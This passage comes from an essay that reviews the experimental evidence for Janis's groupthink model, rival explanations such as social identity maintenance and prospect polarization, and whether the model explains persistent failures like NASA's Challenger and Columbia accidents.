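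Johnson's own circle fits the model less well. The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, described a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government, in which the loudest voices prevailed and others often went unheard. Officials in such a place may keep quiet, and their silence may do great harm, but they are not protecting the harmony of a group they love. The generals before the Bay of Pigs present the same difficulty.

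Aldag reports that during the pandemic the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in *The Guardian* that blaming groupthink for mistakes over Covid was obscuring the real reasons for the bad decisions. Their objection has some force even against the inquiry's more careful use of the word. Saying that advisers suffered from groupthink means that they agreed too readily. It doesn't explain whether they deferred to a senior colleague, trusted an old plan, or had all trained in the same field, which a government would need to know to get better advice next time.

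## What did experiments find, and is cohesion the cause?

Experimenters can roughly test whether cohesion causes bad decisions by forming many groups, making some of them close-knit, and giving them all the same problem. Historians can't vary cohesion in a past case such as the Bay of Pigs. Janis wanted such experiments. As Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues recall in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), he wrote in 1982 that any advice based on his theory would be speculative until controlled experiments and other systematic research supported it. Few researchers took up the work, and Esser found only eleven laboratory studies to review in 1998.

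### The first experiment

Matie Flowers published the first experiment on groupthink in 1977, and many later ones resemble it. Its set-up is described in *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (Rajakumar, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that reviews this research. Flowers formed 40 groups, each with three students and a leader. In half of the groups the leader recruited people they already knew, and in the other half the members were strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to be "open", withholding their own view until everyone had spoken and encouraging discussion of every option. She trained the others to be "closed", stating a preference first, not inviting discussion of each alternative, and stressing the need to agree.

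The groups had 30 minutes to decide what to do about a school in crisis, where one problem was an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. Flowers counted the solutions that members proposed and the facts they used. If Janis was right, groups of friends with a closed leader should have done worst.

Groups with closed leaders did propose fewer solutions and use fewer facts than groups with open leaders. But groups of friends did no worse than groups of strangers under either kind of leader, and Flowers suggested that a revised theory might drop cohesion as a critical variable.

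However, one null result from 40 groups is weak evidence. An experiment with 20 groups of friends and 20 of strangers has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Flowers could easily have missed a moderate effect. She also acknowledged that the friends in her groups had much shallower ties than the officials Janis wrote about, who had known one another longer and worked and socialised together.

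### Other ways of making a group close-knit

In 1978 John Courtright tried to create cohesion among first-year students at the University of Iowa. After a preliminary discussion, he kept some groups of four together and told them that a questionnaire had shown they were highly compatible. He reshuffled the rest and told them he could not match them well. Each group then had 25 minutes to recommend the best way to recruit students to the university. He told some groups that time was short and cooperation necessary, told others that they had plenty of time and that arguing was the best way to solve a problem, and gave the rest only the time limit.

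In Courtright's experiment, the cohesive groups told to cooperate voiced the least disagreement, as Janis would predict, but their solutions were no worse than those of other groups. Esser takes this result to show that cohesive groups were more likely to follow an instruction to limit disagreement. If so, the members may have been complying with the experimenter rather than protecting their friendship. The experiment had only 24 groups across six conditions, about four in each.

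In 1984, Callaway and Esser also told some groups that their members were compatible, to make them more cohesive. They gave half the groups written advice on deciding well, such as considering every option and questioning possible decisions. In one task, groups ranked items saved from a burning ship by their usefulness for survival, and the researchers could score these rankings against an expert ranking. Neither the cohesion treatment nor the advice affected the quality of the decisions.

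The researchers then sorted the groups again by how cohesive the members said they were. On the shipwreck task, moderately cohesive groups now did best, and highly cohesive groups without the advice disagreed least and decided worst. This is the pattern Janis described, but the second analysis was no longer an experiment. Members rated their group after working together, so a bad discussion could have influenced their ratings. Results from a second task, a puzzle about trading horses, did not support Janis's model even after the groups were re-sorted. The researchers thought the puzzle unsuitable because it has a single correct answer that soon becomes obvious.

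In 1985, Carrie Leana compared cohesive groups, which had worked together on class projects for 15 weeks, with groups of strangers on a problem about laying off employees. The cohesive groups shared *more* of the information that only one member had, which she took as a sign of less self-censorship.

In 1986 Moorhead and Montanari studied 45 teams of business students who had competed in a management simulation for three months. They used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in a proposed chain of causes. Members of more cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and discussed more alternatives, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Reviewers disagree about a third result. Aldag and Fuller say cohesion increased dissent, while Esser says cohesive teams discouraged it more. The confusion probably comes from the name of the measure. According to Rajakumar,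 the researchers' scale was for *discouraged* dissent, so a high score meant the team disliked objections. If so, Esser's reading is right and this result supports Janis.

In 1994 Mullen and three colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in a meta-analysis, which can detect effects that single studies are too small to show. They found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. But their data suggested that cohesion may go with worse decisions in larger groups, and also when it comes from members liking one another rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group.

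In 1993 Bernthal and Insko tested a similar distinction with 46 groups of three women students. They led members to believe their group was good at the task, good at getting on, both, or neither. Groups that thought they got on well reported more of the feelings Janis associated with groupthink, such as invulnerability and moral certainty. Groups that thought they were good at the task but not at getting on reported the least. If liking and shared purpose have opposite effects, a study that mixes them could find no effect of cohesion.

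### When a threat is added

Turner and colleagues thought earlier experimenters had left out the threat. They gave 60 groups of three students a problem about a factory team slowed by an ageing worker, Joe, whose unfinished work kept piling up. Groups tend to settle on removing Joe, which scores 3 on a seven-point quality scale. A better answer, such as rotating the workers every hour, scores 7.

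To make some groups cohesive, the researchers gave each a name, such as Barracuda, and had the members list what they had in common. Other groups listed their differences. The researchers also told half the groups that a camera was recording them, and that recordings of badly functioning groups would be used in classes on campus and in corporate training. The table gives the average quality of the solutions.

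| | Less cohesive groups | Cohesive groups |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| Threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Under threat, the cohesive groups did much worse than the less cohesive ones. Without a threat they appeared to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are the best experimental support for Janis. Averaged across groups with and without a threat, the scores were almost the same, at 2.9 for the cohesive groups and 3.1 for the others. If cohesion helps calm groups and harms threatened ones, earlier researchers who did not vary threat might well have found no effect.

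But bad decisions did not go together with the symptoms. The symptoms were not strongest in the threatened, cohesive groups, which also did not report fewer alternatives or remember fewer facts than the others. They had in fact discussed and rejected somewhat better solutions (2.93 on average) than the unthreatened cohesive groups had (2.02). This last result was only marginally significant, but it suggests that their trouble lay in choosing between solutions, not in thinking of them. The groups with neither cohesion nor a threat did just as badly, and Janis's model doesn't explain why. (He suggested elsewhere that such groups may bargain to win instead of solving the problem.)

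The treatments also may not have worked. In the first experiment, members of the named groups did not rate themselves as more cohesive than members of the other groups did. Turner and colleagues repeated the treatment with 72 students and found a difference on two better-established scales, but again found none on their own scale.

Every group in the later experiment received the cohesion treatment, so the evidence that threat reverses the effect of cohesion comes only from the first 60 groups. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports less clear-cut results from 31 groups of male students in a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups that came to feel much more threatened solved problems less well, whether their cohesion rose or stayed the same. High and rising cohesion also went with worse problem solving.

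### Directive leaders and rules for discussion

The results for directive leadership, in which a leader promotes a preferred option, are more consistent. Leana and Flowers both found that groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions. In Leana's study, these groups tended to adopt the leader's choice, but their members privately agreed with the group's decision less than members of other groups did. These students were complying, whereas Janis emphasised sincere agreement. In 1994 Richardson found that members of groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mindguarding and mentioned fewer facts.

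Aldag and Fuller object that the cause and the effect overlap almost by definition. A leader who promotes one view and prevents open discussion of the others has already made the group's survey of alternatives incomplete. Flowers told her closed leaders not to encourage discussion of each option. Their groups unsurprisingly discussed fewer options, which shows that the leaders followed instructions and the members let them.

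Fodor and Smith's 1982 experiment partly avoids this objection because they chose leaders by a personality score for the need for power and did not tell them how to behave. Groups whose leaders had a greater need for power considered fewer options, used fewer facts and showed less moral concern. It is still unclear whether directive leaders cause worse *decisions*. As Turner and Pratkanis noted in 1998, the experiments on cohesion and leadership had found no harm to performance, and Flowers had not measured the quality of decisions. Moorhead and Montanari even found that teams whose leaders promoted a solution considered more alternatives.

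The evidence on decision procedures is weaker. Courtright's experiment with instructions and Callaway and Esser's second analysis both suggest that how a group approaches a problem matters, at least when the group is cohesive. In 1993 Kameda and Sugimori found that groups required to decide unanimously made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. This fits Janis's worry about agreement, but a unanimity rule makes people agree whether or not they care about one another. Callaway, Marriott and Esser tested procedures again in 1985 with 28 groups and found no effect on decision quality. However, groups of dominant people, who presumably mind arguments less, felt less anxious and made better decisions. This supports Janis's view that stress is part of the problem.

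### A test of the whole model

Most experimenters varied two conditions and measured a handful of results. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables that he identified in the model. He put 256 students into 64 groups of four and, according to Rajakumar, gave them 50 minutes to make a decision based on a newspaper story about executives at a nuclear energy company. He recorded and analysed the discussions. Park confirmed two of the 23 relationships that Janis's model predicts. Aldag adds that seven others were significant in the opposite direction.

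At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 23 tests of relationships that do not exist would produce about one significant result by chance. The two confirmations are close to that number, but seven reversals are far too many to be chance. This is only a rough guide, because the tests were not independent. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct". Aldag thinks that was much too kind, which seems right for the individual links. Park did find some support for the broad sequence, in which antecedents affect symptoms, symptoms affect decision defects, and defects affect quality.

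Defenders of Janis can point out that Park assembled his groups for the experiment and measured their cohesion but did nothing to create it. If cohesion is necessary, most of his groups may have been unable to develop groupthink, whatever the other conditions. That would explain the 14 relationships that showed no clear effect in either direction, but not the seven reversals.

### Are student groups a fair test?

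This defence applies to nearly all of the experiments. Aldag and Fuller, themselves critics of the theory, noted in 1993 that every experimenter had used students and hypothetical or simulated decisions, and that nobody had tested military strategists, managers or politicians. Laboratory groups also lack the lasting power relations and political manoeuvring of a real organisation. The threats were mild as well. In Turner and colleagues' first experiment, the groups that felt most threatened rated their tension at about 2.5 out of 7.

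Students can feel real pressure in a longer exercise. In 1985 Gladstein and Reilly had 24 teams of business students run companies in a six-day simulation. They surprised the teams with natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and at one point cut the time for decisions from three hours to 45 minutes. Greater threat raised stress and narrowed the information teams used, much as Janis and Mann would expect, but it did not concentrate influence among fewer team members.

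Outside the laboratory, Choi and Kim asked company teams about crises they had been through. They compared behaviour ratings from half of each team's members with performance ratings from the other half, so that one person's mood could not affect both. Concurrence-seeking was only weakly related to poor performance (a correlation of −0.19, not significant). Teams that dealt more with people outside the team did considerably better (0.56), which fits Janis's warning about insulation, but outsiders may also be more willing to help a team that is already doing well. Choi and Kim did not measure cohesion itself. Riskin and colleagues later studied professional medical teams, but few other researchers have studied groups other than students.

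The defence is strongest for cohesion. An experimenter can quickly get a leader to act bossy, but cannot make strangers feel as close as a president's closest advisers may. Still, Leana's students had worked together for slightly longer than Kennedy's advisers had before the Bay of Pigs. And if only groups at the top of government are close enough to test the model, the evidence has to come from historical cases, where cohesion varied too little to show its effect.

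### Do cohesive groups speak more freely?

Leana, Moorhead and Montanari, and Turner and colleagues all found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Critics treat this as evidence against Janis because self-censorship is one of his eight symptoms of groupthink. But Janis expected in 1971 that fear would silence fewer people in a cohesive group, and a member who sincerely agrees has nothing to censor. The finding therefore contradicts his list of symptoms more than his explanation of them.

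His explanation instead predicts that members of cohesive groups will sincerely agree with the group's decision more often, including when it is bad. The limited evidence doesn't support this. In Flowers's experiment, friends agreed with their group's decision no more than strangers did. In Callaway and Esser's second analysis, agreement was highest in the moderately cohesive groups. This is a more serious problem for Janis than the finding that friends speak freely.

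The measures of self-censorship also differ from what Janis meant, which was members keeping their misgivings to themselves. Leana recorded whether members shared the facts she had given them. Turner and colleagues asked how uncomfortable members felt about raising points that others might dislike. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 1.64 in cohesive groups and 1.99 in the others, so hardly anyone in either kind of group felt uncomfortable.

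Janis had another possible reply. According to Rajakumar, Janis thought Kennedy's advisers had become cohesive but were not yet at the stage where they could be completely frank. On this view, cohesion makes people hold back while they are unsure of their place, but lets them speak freely once they feel secure. Leana also thought that members of a mature group are secure enough to challenge one another. Testing this would require following the same groups for months or years from their first meeting, which none of these experimenters did.

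### Protecting the group's image

Several researchers have kept part of Janis's description but proposed a different cause. The explanation with the most experimental support is social identity maintenance, which Turner and Pratkanis (1994) set out in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*. Members first come to see themselves as a group and to think well of it, though they need not like one another. When something threatens that good opinion, they put their effort into protecting the group's image and have less left for solving the problem.

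Turner and colleagues compared this with self-handicapping, in which someone who fears failure arranges an excuse in advance, as a student might by going out the night before an exam. If threatened groups decide badly for a similar reason, giving them a ready-made excuse should help. The researchers tested this with 41 groups, all of which received the cohesion treatment. Solutions averaged 3.66 in the groups that faced no threat and 2.17 in those that faced the threat of the training video. The remaining groups faced the same threat but had background music as an excuse. The researchers had described the music as very distracting, and a sign in view of the camera showed that it was playing. These groups averaged 3.68.

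Janis's account gives no reason to expect the excuse to help. The excuse did not bring in an outside expert, a fairer leader or a better procedure. Nor did it make the members calmer, since the groups with music did well while reporting at least as much threat as the threatened groups without it. Haste does not explain the bad decisions either, because threatened groups without music spent about 26 minutes on the task and unthreatened groups about 20.

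It is less clear what the excuse changed. The groups with and without music did not differ on any of the symptoms, and the researchers did not directly measure whether anyone was protecting the group's image. They thought it unlikely that the music had simply made people try harder, partly because it had not affected performance in a pretest of 40 groups. Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, again found that cohesive groups under a collective threat did worse. It would help if researchers with no stake in the model repeated the experiment with the excuse.

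### Gambling to avoid a loss

In 1989 the management scholar Glen Whyte proposed an explanation based on how people see their options. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Most people avoid gambles when they stand to gain but accept them when every option looks like a loss. For example, many would rather take an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain, although the gamble costs more on average.

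A group can magnify this tendency. If each of seven advisers independently has a 70 per cent chance of preferring the gamble, a majority will prefer it 87 per cent of the time. If pressure toward uniformity then leads the minority to agree, the group will gamble more often than its members would alone, and discussion may push their views further in the same direction. Whyte called the result prospect polarization.

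An experiment could distinguish Whyte's theory from Janis's by changing only how a problem is described. Whyte predicts that similar groups will be more cautious if the same choice is described by what they might save rather than what they might lose, even though none of Janis's conditions have changed. His theory fits Kennedy's reluctance to cancel the Bay of Pigs landing quite well, but it explains why a group takes a risk better than why it fails to find out how big the risk is. Aldag and Fuller note that Whyte still considered groupthink a relevant but incomplete explanation.

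In 1998 Whyte argued that the key condition is collective efficacy, a group's shared belief in its own ability, rather than cohesion. A group with too much collective efficacy sees little reason to check its plans. Janis expected groupthink after a recent failure had lowered members' self-esteem. Whyte's argument implies nearly the opposite, because inflated confidence should be most common after a run of successes. Koerber and Neck (2003), in *Groupthink and sports*, found support for Whyte in a decision by the Major League Baseball umpires' union. The union had its members resign as a bargaining tactic, and some lost their jobs as a result. This is one case with a known bad ending, so it has the same weakness as Janis's own cases.

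Both men may be describing something real. Esser reports that Paul 't Hart and his colleagues distinguished groups that avoid thinking about a likely failure from groups carried away by the prospect of a great success. If there are two types, a study that combines them could easily find that confidence makes no difference.

### Groupthink in ordinary groups

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that Janis was right about the symptoms but wrong about how unusual they are. In his "ubiquity model", people censor themselves, disparage outsiders and reach an illusory consensus in many kinds of everyday groups. This happens when members identify with the group to some degree, the group has a recognisable norm or emerging view, and members lack confidence in their own judgement on the matter. It doesn't require a crisis, an overbearing leader or a close-knit group.

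Baron's model predicts many of the symptoms in a routine meeting of people who barely know one another, where Janis would expect few. It also explains why experimenters found so little effect when they varied cohesion. If a modest sense of belonging is enough to produce the symptoms, even groups of strangers may have had it, and making them closer would add little. Baron's and Whyte's claims about confidence are compatible, because a member can doubt his own judgement while trusting the group's.

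In Baron's model, the symptoms of groupthink occur almost everywhere, so they are of little use for telling good groups from bad ones. Many groups with these symptoms must decide well, perhaps because the view they settle on happens to be right. The model would need a further condition to explain when the symptoms do harm.

### Talking about what everyone already knows

Groups can also reach a bad consensus without any pressure to agree. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him. The members could have pooled their information, but they mostly talked about what they all knew.

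Simple probability explains much of this, without assuming that members are afraid, loyal or fond of one another. If *n* members know a fact, and each has a chance *p* of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all four members know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

This tendency should appear among strangers with no stake in agreeing, and the mistakes it causes should disappear when everyone has the same facts. But Janis's theory implies that a cohesive group can go wrong even when it has all the facts. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) reviews studies in which discussion worked well. Small groups with no time pressure made excellent use of what their members knew because arguing let them judge the evidence behind each opinion, although members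 can only judge evidence that someone mentions.

Groups that discuss only information their members already share may also appear to have groupthink. Choi and Kim cite a 1992 report by Janet Sniezek that discussing shared information makes members more confident in a decision and more committed to it. An observer might mistake that confidence for an illusion of invulnerability.

The same problem affects how experimenters measure self-censorship. Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana all gave each member some facts that nobody else had, and Esser recommends this method because an observer can check objectively whether a member withheld them. But a student who never mentions one of these facts may have forgotten it or may not have seen that it mattered. To count the silence as self-censorship, a researcher would also have to ask the student afterwards whether they thought of the fact during the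 discussion and why they didn't mention it.

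## Does the model fail to explain persistence?

Janis's chart ends with a decision and its chance of success. But some of the groups he studied kept making the same kind of mistake for years, and the chart doesn't show why nobody corrected it. In *Dysmemic Pressure* (2024), a preprint about why organisations deceive themselves, Jeremy McEntire objects that the model "operates at the group level" and does not explain why the dynamics persist or resist intervention.

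McEntire makes this objection in one sentence, before presenting his own theory about incentives and the spread of ideas. His summary of Janis also omits the antecedent conditions and instead lists six of the eight symptoms as the conditions under which cohesive groups decide badly. This omission matters because several of the real antecedents are lasting features of an organisation.

Aldag and Fuller had made a similar criticism in 1993 and argued it more fully. They pointed out that Janis's remedies apply to one decision at a time, while the causes of bad decisions may lie in the wider organisation. People in a meeting are also still dealing with what remains of past problems, and they expect to work together on future ones. Aldag and Fuller therefore included the group's history and the likelihood of future contact in their own model of group problem-solving.

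### Four things that can persist

Here, something persists if it continues after there is reason to abandon it. Suppose the ferry company bought its three catamarans, and the boats now spend half of every winter in harbour. The policy would persist if the managers bought a fourth. A false belief would persist if Tom went on thinking that the boats handle well and blamed the skippers. A habit of silence would persist if Anna, who always doubted the fuel estimate, saw the bills and still said nothing. And the pattern would return under new members if, ten years later, all five managers had retired and their successors approved a bad harbour scheme in much the same way.

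Each of these can happen without the others. The company may keep the boats because it can't sell them, even though nobody believes in them any more. Anna may keep quiet long after the boats are gone. A theory that explains why Tom keeps his belief may therefore not explain the case of the new managers, and McEntire does not distinguish these cases.

### The argument in steps

McEntire doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it seems to need four premises.

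1. The model describes what a group is like while it makes a decision.
2. To explain persistence, a theory must show why no member gains by deviating from the pattern, or what reproduces the pattern.
3. The model shows neither.
4. The dynamics do persist, and they resist correction.

The last premise is there because a theory is not at fault for failing to explain something that doesn't happen.

Janis and Mann's chart mostly fits the description in the first premise. No arrow leads from the outcome back to the group. Aldag and Fuller also note that Janis concentrated on how groups define a problem and choose a solution. He paid less attention to how they carry out the decision, and did not explicitly consider the later stage of checking whether it is working, when a group would have to notice that it should stop.

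However, the chart contains most of a feedback loop. Janis listed low self-esteem as an antecedent and recent failure as one of its sources, so if groupthink makes failure more likely, each failure could lead to more groupthink. There is little evidence for this, since the 1996 study of Cold War crises found no association between a recent failure and faulty decisions. The structural antecedents offer a simpler explanation. An organisation that keeps faults such as insulation should go on producing groupthink even after everyone in the group has been replaced, though this doesn't explain why nobody fixes those faults.

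### What would count as an explanation?

One way to explain persistence is to show that the pattern is an equilibrium, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If each ferry manager would lose standing by being the only one to criticise the boats, each will keep quiet this month and, if nothing changes, next month too. They might all prefer a meeting in which everyone spoke frankly, but none can bring that about alone.

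Some persistent patterns don't need this kind of explanation. Tom doesn't weigh the consequences of admitting that the boats are bad, because he thinks they are good. A pattern can also last simply because its cause does, as a wall stays damp while the gutter leaks. The second premise is acceptable if "what reproduces the pattern" covers these cases, but then Janis can meet its requirement more easily.

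The objection that the model works at the level of the group is weak by itself, because a group-level theory fails to explain persistence only if it has no process that keeps the behaviour going. If a committee of twelve never criticises its chair and replaces its longest-serving member every year, each newcomer sees eleven people keeping quiet, assumes this is how the committee behaves, and does the same. After twelve years none of the original members is left, but the silence continues. A group norm and the way people learn it explain this persistence without reference to each member's pay or ambitions.

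McEntire also can't object merely that Janis leaves the antecedents of groupthink unexplained, because McEntire's own theory has a similar gap. He concedes that it assumes members' interests diverge from the organisation's, and that it doesn't address why organisations develop structures that make them diverge.

### What Janis did explain

Janis wrote more about persistence in his first article than his later chart suggests. He described a common norm of staying loyal to the group by sticking with its policies, even when they were "obviously working out badly" and troubled every member's conscience. He called this norm one of the key characteristics of groupthink. Members rationalise away warnings each time they recommit to a past decision, and their pressure on doubters reinforces the norm.

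Janis also suggested that setbacks give a group a motive to persist. An administrator starts to doubt his past decisions whenever he hears of a setback, particularly if prominent former supporters now criticise him. Members of the group then seek unanimity to keep up one another's morale, and they reaffirm the policy. When the policy produces another setback, the process starts again. If this is right, bad news can strengthen a group's commitment, as Janis thought it did among Johnson's advisers on Vietnam.

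The third premise is therefore false for policies and beliefs. Janis does explain why they persist, and he includes a process that repeats. His explanation may be wrong, since Kramer's account of a president who fears the political damage of losing would also predict that he carries on.

Janis's model explains silence less well. He explained members' behaviour by their need for one another's support, and said little about how speaking up might help or harm them. Aldag and Fuller quote Matie Flowers's remark, from her 1977 experiment, that he had not dealt with how much power a leader has over the members. They also argue that much conformity may be political, with members agreeing in public because it is prudent. A theory that leaves out such incentives can't easily explain why Anna would keep quiet after she stops caring about her colleagues, or why she might speak up once another firm offers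 her a job.

The model also makes no clear prediction about turnover. Replacing half of a close-knit group should weaken members' attachment to one another, and so reduce groupthink. But if Carrie Leana was right that people challenge one another more readily once they feel secure in a group, newcomers may be more prone to groupthink. Janis did not say which effect would be stronger.

An organisation that brings in outside experts and impartial leaders has removed two of the model's antecedents, so groupthink should become less likely. The model does not cover whether later managers will keep these reforms, so it also does not account for relapse.

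### Two shuttle accidents

To support the claim that organisations resist correction, McEntire cites, among other evidence, failure rates of 60 to 80 per cent for efforts to change them. Those figures are not specific to groupthink, and a change programme can miss its targets without the organisation returning to its old habits. NASA is a better test, because investigators examined its decisions after two fatal accidents seventeen years apart.

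According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, groupthink was the dominant explanation of the *Challenger* launch until 1996, when the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a different one. She had expected to find misconduct. As she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had been reckless. But documents in the National Archives showed her that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

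Vaughan found what she called the "normalization of deviance", in which people accept a small departure from a standard, treat it as a precedent, and gradually come to see larger departures as normal. Under the shuttle's design, hot gas was not supposed to erode the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. When erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, engineers analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and flights continued.

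Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why later warnings had so little effect. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage followed conditions they thought unlikely to recur, such as three nights of record cold before a launch in January 1985. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was performing as predicted. Each safe return strengthened this belief, though it proved little. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights about 38 per cent of the time.

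Vaughan added two influences from the wider organisation. Under what she called a culture of production, budgets and schedules left no time to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Senior officials knew about the erosion but relied on the project's own engineers and managers to judge the risk, so each review confirmed the previous judgement.

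After the accident, the managers responsible for the decision retired early or were transferred. NASA moved control of the shuttle to its headquarters, let engineers attend every stage of the pre-launch review, and set up a central safety office. The shuttle flew again in September 1988 and completed 87 missions. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

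Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), several practices from the time of *Challenger* "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected results. The table compares the two cases.

| | *Challenger* | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Hot gas eroded the O-rings | Foam damaged the heat-resistant tiles |
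| Late warning | In January 1985 gas got past one O-ring and reached the second | In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster |
| Earlier concern | Engineers left a trail of worried memos | Investigators found no such trail |
| Final discussion | 34 people, in one evening before launch | Staff across the agency, during a 16-day flight |
| Engineers' request | No launch below 53°F | Satellite images of the damage |
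| Managers' response | They wanted proof that launching was unsafe | They wanted proof that the images were necessary |
| Safety staff | Nobody told them about the discussion | They attended the managers' meeting and challenged nothing |

### Was it groupthink that came back?

Some of the evidence looks like groupthink. The Board describes an unwillingness to listen to outside experts and a "culture of invincibility" before both accidents. At the end of the *Challenger* teleconference, a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Before *Columbia*'s return, the engineers studying the foam strike left a slide about the need for better images out of their presentation.

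But the engineers gave reasons for their silence that had little to do with friendship. Those who still objected to launching *Challenger* testified that their managers' authority intimidated them, that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked figures to support their case. Others with useful information thought they didn't hold the right position to offer it. The people who had accepted the erosion and the foam strikes over the years were spread across several centres and contractors, hardly one close-knit group.

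NASA's procedures are a greater difficulty for Janis, who thought methodical procedure protected a group. The pre-launch review had four levels, was open to everyone and was meant to be adversarial. It still approved the flaws every time, and Vaughan found that following all the rules convinced people they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. (The managers' meetings during *Columbia*'s flight were irregular and loosely run, which suits Janis better.)

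Vaughan's explanation therefore fits the years before each accident better than groupthink does, though groupthink may help to describe the final discussions. Her explanation also accounts for why the pattern returned under new managers. The agency still had ambitious goals and too little money, and its safety staff still depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise.

This is a problem for McEntire's argument. If groupthink caused the shuttle accidents, they are a good example of a pattern that Janis's model can't fully explain. If something else caused them, they don't show that groupthink persists, only that organisations can repeat their mistakes for reasons outside the model, which Janis could accept.

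### Did the problem resist correction?

It is unclear whether NASA ever got rid of the problem, whatever its right name. Steven Wallace, a member of the Board, says in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* that it "didn't get fixed last time". The Board's report says both that dangerous aspects of the 1986 culture "remained unchanged" and that managers undid reforms over time.

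There is evidence for each. NASA never gave its new safety office direct authority over safety staff at its centres, as the *Challenger* commission had recommended, so that reform was incomplete from the start. NASA did increase safety staffing after 1986, but cut it again as money grew tighter. Over the decade before *Columbia*, the shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. An article published by NASA (2013) describes a cycle in which engineers add costly checks after failures, and managers cut them back after a run of successes until something fails again. If so, the successes that follow a correction help to bring the problem back.

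At least one reform made matters worse. After *Challenger*, NASA began to classify familiar problems as "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. It classified foam strikes as in-family, and they received less attention as a result.

We can't tell from the flight record whether the reforms helped. If the risk of losing a shuttle had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the actual rate through *Columbia*, there would still have been about a one in five chance of 87 safe flights in a row. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan warns that after a second disaster, people tend to overlook the mistakes that the reforms prevented. She wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so its findings are not an independent check on her theory. But Sally Ride, the former astronaut who served on both investigations, also noticed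 "echoes" of *Challenger*.

The evidence of resistance is clearer after *Columbia*. Vaughan reports that NASA began designing a new safety centre before it had seen the details of the Board's recommendations. When the Board recommended something different in its report, people inside the agency resisted it, partly because it did not fit their ideas about who should be accountable. NASA also advertised for a contractor to help change its deadline-driven culture, and at first gave bidders three weeks, over Christmas, to reply.

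Kennedy's advisers adapted much faster. Janis thought Kennedy's new procedures helped them handle the missile crisis well, only eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs. So bad group dynamics can sometimes be corrected. Unlike NASA's administrators, Kennedy could change his own meetings without asking anyone for money. McEntire predicts that only an outside shock will correct a badly distorted organisation, and that the improvement may be temporary. Both the Bay of Pigs and *Challenger* were shocks of that kind, so his prediction doesn't explain why the two groups responded so differently.

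Eighteen months under one president is also too short to show that an improvement will last. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy stayed on under Johnson, and Janis classed the escalation in Vietnam as groupthink. If he was right about both cases, the advisers lost their better habits after the president changed. The antecedent in his model was the lack of a *tradition* of impartial leadership, but he did not explain how one president's good practice becomes a tradition that the next will follow.

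## Why might members who privately disagree stay silent?

Janis's model has trouble explaining why Anna would keep hiding her doubts about the ferry company's fuel estimate once she stopped caring about her colleagues. Psychologists and economists have proposed reasons why people might stay silent even if they feel little or no affection for the group. Anna may misread what the others think, or she may benefit more from telling Ruth what Ruth expects to hear. Ruth may have good reason to discount whatever Anna says, so speaking up would achieve nothing. Or the others may treat any question as an attack.

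### Pluralistic ignorance

In pluralistic ignorance, many members privately disagree, but each wrongly thinks the others agree. Aldag traces the idea to the psychologist Richard Schanck, who wrote in 1932 that each doubter believes he is alone and so stays silent. Schanck studied a small rural community whose members publicly supported their church's rules against cards, tobacco and alcohol, though many broke them in private.

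A member with private doubts may read her colleagues' silence as confidence, even though she is silent too. But silence is a poor sign of agreement, because several people can have doubts without any of them speaking up. If six members have doubts and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of voicing them, all six will stay silent 53 per cent of the time.

In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a similar pattern among students at Princeton, who on average said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the typical student. This could not be true of the group as a whole, although some students may have understated their comfort to look sensible to the researchers. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. Some people who go along with a view because they wrongly think others hold it may therefore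 come to believe it.

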